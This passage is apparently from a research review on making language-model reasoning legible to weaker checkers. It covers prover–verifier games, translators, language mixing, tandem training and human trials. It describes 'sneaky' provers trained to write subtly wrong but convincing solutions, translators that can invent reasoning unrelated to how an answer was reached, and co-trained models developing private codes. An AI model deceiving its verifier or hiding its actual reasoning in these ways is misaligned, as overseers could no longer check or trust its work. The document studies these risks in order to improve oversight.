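Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, which the team extended with 100,000 synthetic problems. The smaller one, the verifier, reads a problem and a solution and scores the solution without seeing the correct answer.

A verifier that has only read honest attempts is easy to fool, so the prover also has to practise deceiving it. At the start of each attempt, the prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. A sneaky prover should write a wrong one that convinces it. Training then goes in rounds:

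1. The team collects solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
3. The prover learns, by reinforcement learning, to do well in both roles against this verifier.
4. When the sneaky prover's wrong solutions have become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, the round ends, and its solutions join the collection.

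Both models restart from their original weights each round. Only the collection of solutions carries over, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the previous ones. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

The reward compares each solution with the others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to Julie's salad problem and the verifier gives them the invented scores below. The average is 0.6, and the third column shows each score minus that average.

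| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 2.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Cryptic but correct | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Plausible but wrong | 1.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Garbled and wrong | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1 | −1 |

A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above average gets its relative score as the reward, with the sign flipped if the solution doesn't fit the prover's role. The helpful prover is therefore penalized more for the cryptic correct solution than for the plausible wrong one.

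Kirchner and colleagues made this choice to prioritize convincing the verifier over being right. When they tried a reward under which a correct solution always beats a wrong one, the game went worse, and the sneaky prover stopped needing more training from round to round. They suspect the two roles had settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning much about mistakes.

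When the prover was trained only for correctness, its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The game was meant to prevent this, and the helpful prover's solutions did stay coherent. Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving the numbers, but *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts them at about 80% for correctness alone and 60% for the game, a difference of 20 percentage points.

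At least some of that tax seems specific to the game. The same network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role. The gap between the helpful prover and the correctness-only prover was also narrowing over the rounds. And that prover may have gained some of its lead by working each problem several times, which can catch mistakes but takes more text.

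The verifier's size mattered too. The game worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable and the prover ended up both weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed either case, but the pattern makes sense. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

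### Solve first, explain afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the text that proves it. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution, then writes a new solution for the verifier.

The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky one. In the faithful role, it must end on the solver's answer, right or wrong, and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before. The solver's weights never change, so the game can't make it worse at mathematics.

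The solver and the translator both started as Llama-2-7b-chat, the model West and colleagues used as their junior. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested each system on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

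With the translator, the model solved one fewer problem out of 1,024. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the score fell by nearly 35 points, much more than Kirchner and colleagues had found. That drop probably exaggerates the advantage of decoupling. Kim and Lee's prover had to write its proof without working the problem out first, which they name as another possible main cause of its low score. Their training curves also cover only two rounds, and results in Kirchner and colleagues' game were still improving in later rounds.

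It is less certain whether the translator's text is more legible. The text became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test it on people. The verifier is smaller than the translator but comes from a newer family of models, so it may not be weaker at arithmetic.

The design also creates a new problem, because the translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and by this measure 99.8% of the translations were faithful. But suppose the solver writes "g4 r3 ~ tot. Answer: 7" and the translator writes that the lettuce cost 14 dollars and 14 / 2 = 7. This translation would count as faithful, and anyone could check it, even if the solver got 7 in a completely different way.

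That is acceptable if the reader only wants to know whether 7 is right, but it is a serious weakness if the reader wants to know how the solver got there, because the translator already knows the answer and can invent reasoning that leads to it. The sneaky role trains this skill, and it can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. In tandem training, the reader follows the senior's own solution instead of a translation, although that solution may also fail to reflect how the senior got its answer.

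### Does the strange text do any work?

A translator can leave the solver's text unchanged. Training the solver itself to write plainly would unavoidably reduce its capability if its strangest passages were also its most useful. Several experiments have tested for this by removing strange passages.

The clearest results concern models that switch between English and Chinese. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers when the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark were in Chinese, and in 0.6% when they were in English. On the Chinese problems, it switched about seven times per problem on average.

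Some of the language switches have an obvious use. The model can write "undefined" in one token, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and also has other meanings. At other times, the model switches language altogether when it is stuck, and often still fails.

To test whether switching to English helped, Li and colleagues blocked every English word while the model answered the Chinese problems, but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, or 28 problems out of 500, with a p-value of 0.0017. The same block raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model had probably seen many such problems in Chinese during training, so switching to English meant leaving its stronger language.

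The mixing helps on some problems and hurts on others. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether a given switch would help. Using its predictions to allow or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam problems. These gains varied widely across five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

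The 5.6-point loss isn't a legibility tax as the formula defines it, because Li and colleagues took a model that had already learned to switch languages and blocked it from switching mid-answer. They warn that this kind of interference may itself lower accuracy. A model trained to reason in one language might have learned other ways to express the same things.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment closer to that case. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without their language-consistency reward. The model trained without the reward increasingly mixed languages during training, while the one trained with it kept to one language throughout. The model trained with the reward was about as accurate on mathematics and slightly less accurate on coding. The paper shows these results only as curves, so there is no exact figure for the loss.

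Li and colleagues cite this loss as evidence that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 damaged its accuracy, but the experiment used the much smaller distilled model, and the loss was slight and confined to coding. Together, the two studies suggest that taking a habit away from a model hurts its performance more than training it without the habit. They used different models and tests, so this comparison is tentative.

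Jose's 2025 study of illegible chains of thought covered a wider range of strange text. Accuracy dropped sharply when models had to answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning. But when Jose sampled several answers to the same question, legibility did not predict which were correct.

The two results are compatible. If accuracy falls after a deletion, either the model was using those passages in that solution or the gaps confused it. Resampling comes closer to testing whether the model needed to write that way, because it compares complete solutions the model wrote, some worded more strangely than others. Jose's evidence on this question gives little reason to expect that legible reasoning would reduce capability.

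### A few ordinary words

Jiao and colleagues cite token-level evidence for a link between strangeness and capability, some of it from *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions, SimpleRL and the considerably stronger DAPO. Given the same text, SimpleRL's next-token predictions were almost the same as the original model's at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO's were at more than 83%.

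They then had two models write each solution together. One model wrote by default, and the other supplied the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set threshold. The table shows how many swapped tokens per solution it took to change the result on the 2024 AIME, not counting swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Writes by default | Supplies the other tokens | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
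|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Untrained model | 29 | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Untrained model | DAPO | 280 | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Untrained model | 173 | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

This is a tandem rollout that hands off where the two models disagree most. The second model makes nearly every choice on which they differ, so one would expect it to determine the result. Surprisingly few choices are needed, however, as just 38 tokens, less than 4% of a solution, account for all of SimpleRL's improvement.

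Jiao and colleagues take such findings as a sign that a model reasons well partly because of its "private dialect". But the tokens that Meng and colleagues swapped were mostly ordinary. Where the models differed, the trained model's first choice was among the untrained model's top three more than 80% of the time. The untrained model's replacements were also mostly plausible, and a person might consider many of them interchangeable with the originals, but they still led to wrong solutions. Training can therefore change a model's token choices in ways that greatly affect accuracy without making its reasoning harder to read.

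This may also explain why the strong drift penalty in Jiao and colleagues' experiments reduced accuracy so much. Such a penalty is strongest at the positions where the trained model differs most from the original, and the gains come from those positions. A method that aims at legibility doesn't need to change most of them.

### When helping another model raises accuracy

Legibility training can even leave a model more accurate. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward a model when a second model can finish its work. The model being trained, the generator, first writes a complete solution. The software cuts the solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to a smaller frozen model, the receiver, which writes an ending. The reward is

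0.1 × (generator's own answer is correct) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer is correct)

plus a small term for correct formatting.

The receiver acts as a junior, but there is only one handoff, and the generator never has to continue from the receiver's words. The generator also gets credit for its own answer, whereas a senior's only reward depends on the joint solution.

The main generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters as the receiver. Lee and colleagues trained it on 3,000 competition problems and compared it with the same model after ordinary RLVR. These are average accuracies for the generator working alone:

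| Test set | Ordinary RLVR | With the transfer reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.0% | 34.8% |

Tandem training scored higher than ordinary RLVR on all five benchmarks. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the receiver adds only about 7% to the computation in each training step. The generator reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 steps, while ordinary RLVR needed 100 steps and 2.3 times the computation to reach the same score.

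Lee and colleagues think the second reward helps because it carries information about the middle of a solution. A muddled argument can still end on the right number, but a receiver that has to continue from it will often fail. A less welcome possibility is that the generator learned to state its answer early, leaving the receiver little to do. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem increased the generator's lead over ordinary RLVR from 0.7 to 5.8 points on the AMC problems and from 0.8 to 2.0 on MATH-500, but reduced it on GSM8K and AIME.

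The result does not hold for every pair of models. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a smaller Llama as the receiver, the transfer reward reached only 45.0% on MATH-500, compared with 50.0% for ordinary RLVR. The transfer reward still did better when they graded the most common of 64 answers. The Qwen generator scored 74.0% on MATH-500 with a Llama receiver, three points lower than with the Qwen receiver.

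Some of the gains are also small enough to be noise. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds but seem to have trained each model only once. In another table, ordinary RLVR scores 76.8% on MATH-500 instead of 76.2%, which would cut the lead over it from 0.8 points to 0.2.

### Costs of the method and costs of the task

The table below brings the results together. A minus sign means that the more legible version did worse.

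| Source | Model | Task | How legibility was measured or imposed | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamade and colleagues | Small Leela, attuned version | Chess | Win share with a weak partner | Won only 12.5% alone against the original |
| West and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, GSM8K specialist | GSM8K | Bracket notation disappears | About −4 points against the same training without a junior; no clear loss with chosen weights |
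| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TRLVR | Competition mathematics | Success with handoffs | −0.7 points |
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family | Grade-school mathematics | Small verifier can check | About −20 points |
| Kim and Lee, ordinary game | Llama-2-7b-chat | Grade-school mathematics | Small verifier can check | −34.7 points |
| Kim and Lee, with translator | Llama-2-7b-chat | Grade-school mathematics | Small verifier can check | −0.1 points |
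| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 in Chinese | English blocked | −5.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | Chinese entrance exam | English blocked | Improved |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics and coding | Reward for using one language | About the same in mathematics; slightly worse in coding |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | Smaller model can finish | +0.8 points |
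| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | Smaller model can finish | −5.0 points |

The rows can't be ranked, because they measure different kinds of legibility in different models. But if two methods make the same model about equally legible on the same task and one reduces its capability less, the difference comes from the method.

The best such pair is in Jiao and colleagues' experiments. The strong drift penalty and TRLVR made the senior's text almost equally predictable to the junior, but the penalty lowered solo accuracy by 5.4 points and TRLVR lowered it by 0.7. The weights West and colleagues chose removed all the jargon and left the specialist about ten points more accurate than the original weights did. Kim and Lee's two systems are a weaker pair because nobody has shown that their outputs are equally legible, but they were tested on the same problems, so the problems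 are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 34 points. Most of the large accuracy losses in text therefore look avoidable.

If the task itself causes the loss of capability, no training method would remove it. Chess is the most likely example. All three seniors that beat Leela's team were far weaker than Leela when each played alone, and a version that Hamade and colleagues trained that kept more of its strength was a worse partner. A player makes one move per turn and can't add an explanation, so the senior has to avoid moves that only a strong player can follow up.

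In mathematics, a writer can often make a solution easier to follow by adding an explanation or changing the method. If the junior has never met generating functions, the senior could explain them or prove the formula by induction instead. People could be expected to solve the problems in these experiments, and many came with written solutions, so a legible route to the answer usually existed. These problems are therefore poorly suited to testing whether legibility unavoidably reduces capability. That test would need problems for which every known solution is beyond the reader or takes too long to explain.

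Explaining the reasoning takes extra tokens, even when accuracy doesn't fall. Kim and Lee's solver can write up to 2,048 tokens, and the translator can then write up to 2,048 more. A comparison of accuracies leaves out this extra text, but whoever runs the model has to pay for it.

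## Does legibility to a weak model carry over to people?

Tandem training is meant to help people, so the case for it assumes that a person can take over wherever a weak model can. In almost all the experiments so far, however, another model had to follow the solution. West and colleagues expect their method to help with oversight and with collaboration between people and AI, but their junior model was Llama 2. No human took part in the chess, GSM8K or TRLVR experiments. The chess study came closest to testing with people, because Maia imitates human players.

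Starting with models is practical because, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, a model can judge far more text than people can, and experimenters can choose how much weaker it is than the writer. They also thought that text a small model could verify might be easier for people to check, and tested this on people.

### Checking a solution in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They were told to overlook clumsy language, judge the mathematics, and guess if time ran out. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

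The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the prover before training. After the prover was trained only for correctness, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the prover itself often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

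The prover–verifier game avoided most of this damage. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the untrained prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The game therefore roughly preserved the solutions' initial legibility to people but didn't improve it. Some of its advantage over correctness-only training may come from length, because contractors had 45 seconds and may have run out of time on the longer solutions that correctness-only training produced.

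The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker and comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They caught most of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions at first but fewer in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have raised their scores, but fatigue would have lowered them even if the solutions had stayed the same.

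OpenAI's examples show the mistakes becoming subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The later solution's arithmetic is correct, so a hurried reader who checks only that will miss the mistake.

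The same pilot tested a variant of the game where the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly. A solution style that helps a model spot mistakes may therefore not help a person, though the pilot's flaws apply here too.

All these results are about checking, and tandem training rewards continuing. The instructions told the contractors that they didn't need to solve the problem themselves. Suppose a solution factors 8,051 like this:

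8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Many people could check every step of the finished line, but far fewer could continue from "8,100 − 49", because they would have to notice that both numbers are squares. People can also continue from a step without checking it. Someone who takes over Julie's salad problem after "8 + 6 = 16" can easily divide by 2 and answer 8 without noticing the mistake.

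Kirchner and colleagues' training method also differs from tandem training. Their verifier learned from solutions written to deceive it, while a tandem junior never learns and no one tries to deceive it. Their experiment makes it more plausible that legibility can carry over from models to people, but it doesn't show that tandem training achieves this.

### Good training material can be hard to read

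The qualities that make a text useful to a model can be very different from those that make it useful to a person. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning on questions about which events overlapped in time. The four were DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought, summaries of these by GPT-4o-mini, explanations also by GPT-4o-mini, and short traces in which a program picked out the relevant facts.

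They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of reasoning, then measured how many questions the models answered correctly. They also had 100 people, 25 for each kind, rate five examples each.

| Reasoning | "I could follow each step", out of 5 | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program's trace | 4.84 | 2.31 |

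People found R1's chains of thought the hardest to follow and the program's traces the easiest, although the program's traces were among the worst training material and R1's chains of thought were the best for three of the four models.

This is a reason not to use a model's benefit from a text as a measure of how clear the text is. But the models in this study learned from the text by changing their weights, whereas a junior has to continue it with its weights frozen. The people only gave their impressions and didn't have to continue or check anything, so a trace that felt easy might still have misled them. The study did not test whether text that a frozen weak model can continue is hard for people.

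### Partners too much alike

A system can also learn to work well with a partner like itself but badly with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and score points by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and serving it on a dish.

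Some agents trained by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. Another trained with a model that imitated human players and was built from about eight recorded games for each kitchen. The first group did very well with each other but much worse with a second human imitation that none of the agents had met. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better with this new partner.

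Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

The failures were often simple. In a ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained with agents like itself usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into a person who came the other way. In another kitchen, it waited for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap was smaller with real people because they learned the agent's habits and worked around them, which the imitation could not do.

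TRLVR resembles the Overcooked set-up that failed in one respect: its junior is a copy of the senior from before training. Good handoffs with this partner are therefore weak evidence about handoffs with a person. The resemblance is less worrying because the junior stays fixed and learned to write from human text, whereas the Overcooked agents trained together and had never encountered human play. People may also adapt to an awkward solution better than a frozen junior can, so the junior's failures could overstate the difficulty a person would have.

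### How two learners could invent a code

Training the junior too could let the two models develop a private code. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would have understood immediately.

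The same thing could happen to the shorthand "g4 r3" in the salad problem. In that invented example, the shorthand earned less reward because the junior succeeded only 30% of the time after it. A junior that was also learning might get better at continuing from the shorthand. If either model were equally likely to continue, the shorthand would start to earn more reward once the junior's success rate passed 80%. Training would then lead the senior to use the shorthand more and make the junior better at using it, whether or not a person could read it.

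A code might not develop, because the shorthand earns less reward at first and the senior might give it up before the junior had learned it. Freezing the junior keeps it from learning a new code through training, but doesn't stop the senior from using oddities that the two models already share. A code could still develop gradually if developers periodically replaced the junior with a newer copy of the senior.

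### More kinds of junior

Jiao and colleagues suggest replacing the single junior with a pool of juniors that differ in skill, style, language or use of tools. A senior that works with all of them is less able to rely on the habits of any one. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar pool for the game Overcooked, and argued that the models imitating people need not each be accurate if together they cover how people behave.

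A calculation with the salad example shows what a pool can and can't do. Suppose that a fraction f of the juniors know the shorthand and succeed 90% of the time after it, while the others succeed 30% of the time. If the senior and a randomly chosen junior are equally likely to continue, the chances of success are:

- shorthand: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × [0.90f + 0.30(1 − f)] = 0.625 + 0.30f
- plain sentence: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.875

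The shorthand earns more reward when f is above about 0.83, so the pool discourages it only if at least one junior in six can't follow it. If only one in ten had trouble, the average reward would still favor the shorthand. And if people have a difficulty that none of the juniors share, even a large pool won't correct for it.

Research on Overcooked gives some support for training with varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045).

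But the partners have to vary in the ways that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game in which onion soup is the efficient choice, so a pool of high-scoring partners contains only onion cooks. An agent from this pool ruins the plans of a person who prefers making tomato soup. Similarly, a pool of juniors that all solve problems with algebra wouldn't prepare a senior for someone who reasons from diagrams.

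Varied partners may not be enough without varied tasks. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained in only one kitchen failed, and the full method did better than a version without varied partners. The paper also reports that the method coordinated better than the alternatives with 73 people, who each played with six different agents. For tandem training, this suggests using a wider range of problems as well as more juniors.

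A pool of language models would need software that lets models with different tokenizers share a solution, and enough memory to hold several juniors. Each rollout would still need only one junior.

### Juniors that make human mistakes

Jiao and colleagues also suggest using junior models that match people at particular skill levels. Maia already provides such models for chess, and Hamade and colleagues report that it was trained on tens of millions of human games.

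Jiao and colleagues write that general-purpose language models have no stand-in for people as well calibrated as Maia is in chess. A low score doesn't make a model a good stand-in, because a student with the same GSM8K score as the Llama 2 junior might fail on different problems and for different reasons. Chess seniors built to play with Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish of about Maia's strength.

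To build a Maia for mathematics, researchers would need many examples of people of known skill continuing partial solutions, including their mistakes. They would train a model to reproduce these continuations, then compare its mistakes and scores with those of people whose work it was not trained on.

A rough imitation of people might still be useful. Training with the human model in Carroll and colleagues' study helped, even though the model predicted real players rather poorly. But *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agent trained this way, like the others from that study, could stall even in the simplest kitchen when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

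### A trial with human partners

A more direct test would ask people to finish the seniors' work. Each participant would get a competition problem, usually with the first part of a solution, and write the rest. Researchers would hide which model had written the opening and assign the problems at random to one of four conditions:

| What the participant gets | Why the trial needs it |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | Shows how often people succeed without any help |
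| An opening by the model before training | Shows whether training made the text easier or harder to continue |
| An opening by the GRPO senior | Provides the comparison for tandem training |
| An opening by the tandem senior | Tests whether tandem training helps people |

The two seniors should be about equally accurate alone, since a more accurate one might win just by providing better openings. Researchers would cut the solutions at blank lines and leave out any opening that already contained the answer. They would also test each participant's skill beforehand, because an opening that helps a strong student may be useless to a weaker one.

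The trial should measure whether participants succeed, how long they take and how many errors they notice. Success alone could mislead, because a participant might ignore the opening and solve the problem from scratch, which would probably take about as long as it takes someone given only the problem. Someone who trusted the opening completely might finish quickly but miss its mistakes. To check for this, researchers could plant similar errors in both seniors' openings and ask participants to mark anything that looks wrong.

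A trial with people would have to be large to detect a small effect. If people succeeded about half the time, it would need roughly 7,000 attempts per senior to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as TRLVR's 2.34-point lead with the junior, at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes an attempt, testing both seniors would take about 2,400 hours of participants' time. A five-point difference would need about 1,600 attempts per senior, or a little over 500 hours in total. These estimates assume that all attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person or on the same problem would not be.

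One of the high-temperature set-ups that produced nonsensical text would make a better baseline than the existing GRPO senior, because people would find its text harder to follow. Training several seniors with each method would show whether the result depended on one lucky run. If the frozen junior also continued the same openings, researchers could see whether it and people could finish the same ones.

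## What happens when the trained model is far beyond its partner?

West and colleagues designed tandem training for a future in which the senior is better than any person, but both of their models were worse at arithmetic than a good student. They argue that a stronger and a weaker model can stand in for a superhuman model and a person because there is still a difference in skill. That difference was modest in their experiments, where the senior solved 39% of the GSM8K problems alone and the English-language junior solved 24%. In TRLVR, the only difference in skill came from training.

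These juniors could also solve some of the problems themselves, whereas a superhuman senior would be most useful on problems that its partner can't solve at all. The gap between Leela and Maia in chess was far larger, but in those games the opposing Maia's blunders could cancel out the junior's, which can't happen in mathematics.

### How the junior's mistakes add up

Suppose that on each of its turns the junior has a chance e of making a mistake that would ruin the solution, and that the senior repairs a share r of these mistakes. If the senior makes no mistakes of its own, a solution with n junior turns succeeds with probability

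(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

Here e(1 − r) is the chance that a turn introduces a mistake that nobody repairs, and the pair has to get through all n turns without one. The table uses invented error rates and 100 junior turns.

| Fatal mistakes per turn (e) | Share repaired (r) | Solutions that succeed | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 37% | 3% |
| 1% | 80% | 82% | 20% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.6% | 95% |
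| 5% | 80% | 37% | 3% |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward. At an 82% success rate, these are the groups in which all eight rollouts succeed. At 0.6%, all eight rollouts fail in nearly every group, so the senior gets almost no information about which steps the junior could have followed.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) in ordinary GRPO between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's performance. Part of this is expected, since a worse model fails more often, but a very weak junior could also make every rollout fail on many problems, even with a strong senior.

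Handing off at every word makes n large. If the junior takes 1,000 turns in a long solution, the pair succeeds at least half the time only if fatal mistakes that go unrepaired occur no more than about once in 1,400 turns. A competent junior can stay within that limit because most words are harmless, but a junior that can't follow the method may not.

### Mistakes don't come evenly

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same on every turn, whatever the pair has already written. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of this formula without repairs, then shows that real models depart from it.

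Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time when answering without written reasoning. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason in writing before answering did not.

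A junior that reads its own mistakes could therefore become less reliable as a solution goes on, and the formula would then be too optimistic. Some tokens also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that every token carries the same risk, and separates tokens by how much they depend on distant text. In Julie's salad problem, a junior can do much more damage by choosing the wrong total than by choosing the wrong word for "pounds".

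Problems also differ in difficulty, so the formula can underestimate how often the pair succeeds and overestimate how much it learns. Suppose the junior never makes a fatal mistake on half the problems and makes one on 10% of its turns on the other half. At the average rate of 5%, the formula gives a success rate of 0.6% over 100 turns. The pair would actually solve about half the problems, but it would learn almost nothing, because the rollouts in nearly every group would either all succeed or all fail.

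The same issue is central to a debate about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. He changed his mind in 2026, after analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same apparent fall, because the agents that last longest are mostly working on easy tasks.

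Zhao proposes running the same task several times, which can help separate the two explanations if the runs are independent. TRLVR already samples eight rollouts per problem, so before relying on an average error rate, researchers could check whether those rollouts tend to succeed and fail together.

### Can the senior repair the damage?

The closest evidence on r comes from Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They took problems that a model could solve, cut off its reasoning partway, inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different problem, and had it continue from there. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved every time without the insertion, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average.

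AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but was one of the worst at recovering, doing so only 33.4% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. With e at 5% and 100 junior turns, those recovery rates would give joint success rates of about 3% and 92%. These success rates are only illustrative, because a long passage about another problem is easier to notice than a 16 where there should be a 14, but may also be harder to ignore.

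Reinforcement learning improved recovery in Li and Goyal's experiments, and tandem training might improve it too, since a senior that fixes its junior's mistakes earns more reward. These repairs preserve the training signal when the junior is weak. But they also reduce the senior's incentive to write clearly, because it can correct the mistakes that its unclear writing causes.

The earlier example of a shorthand step and a plain one shows how large this effect could be. With equal turns, the plain step succeeded 25 percentage points more often. If the senior learned to repair 90% of the failures that followed a junior's turn, that lead would shrink to 0.25 points. A very capable senior could then score well with its junior while remaining hard to follow, so high handoff accuracy would be weaker evidence of legibility as the gap between the two models grew.

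### When there is no good plain route

In that example, the plain step worked nearly as well as the shorthand. On a harder problem, the only good method may be one that the junior can't use. These figures are also invented:

| Route | Senior continues | Junior continues | Equal turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The opaque route earns more reward even though the junior usually fails after it. The plain route would earn more only if the junior took over for the next stretch more than six times in seven, and the pair would then solve just 30% of such problems. Tandem training selects among the routes that the senior can find, so it can't ensure that the junior can follow every insight.

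The senior might do better by explaining the opaque method. But with handoffs at every word, the junior would write about half the explanation without yet understanding the idea. Longer turns would let the senior finish explaining, but they would also help it keep control.

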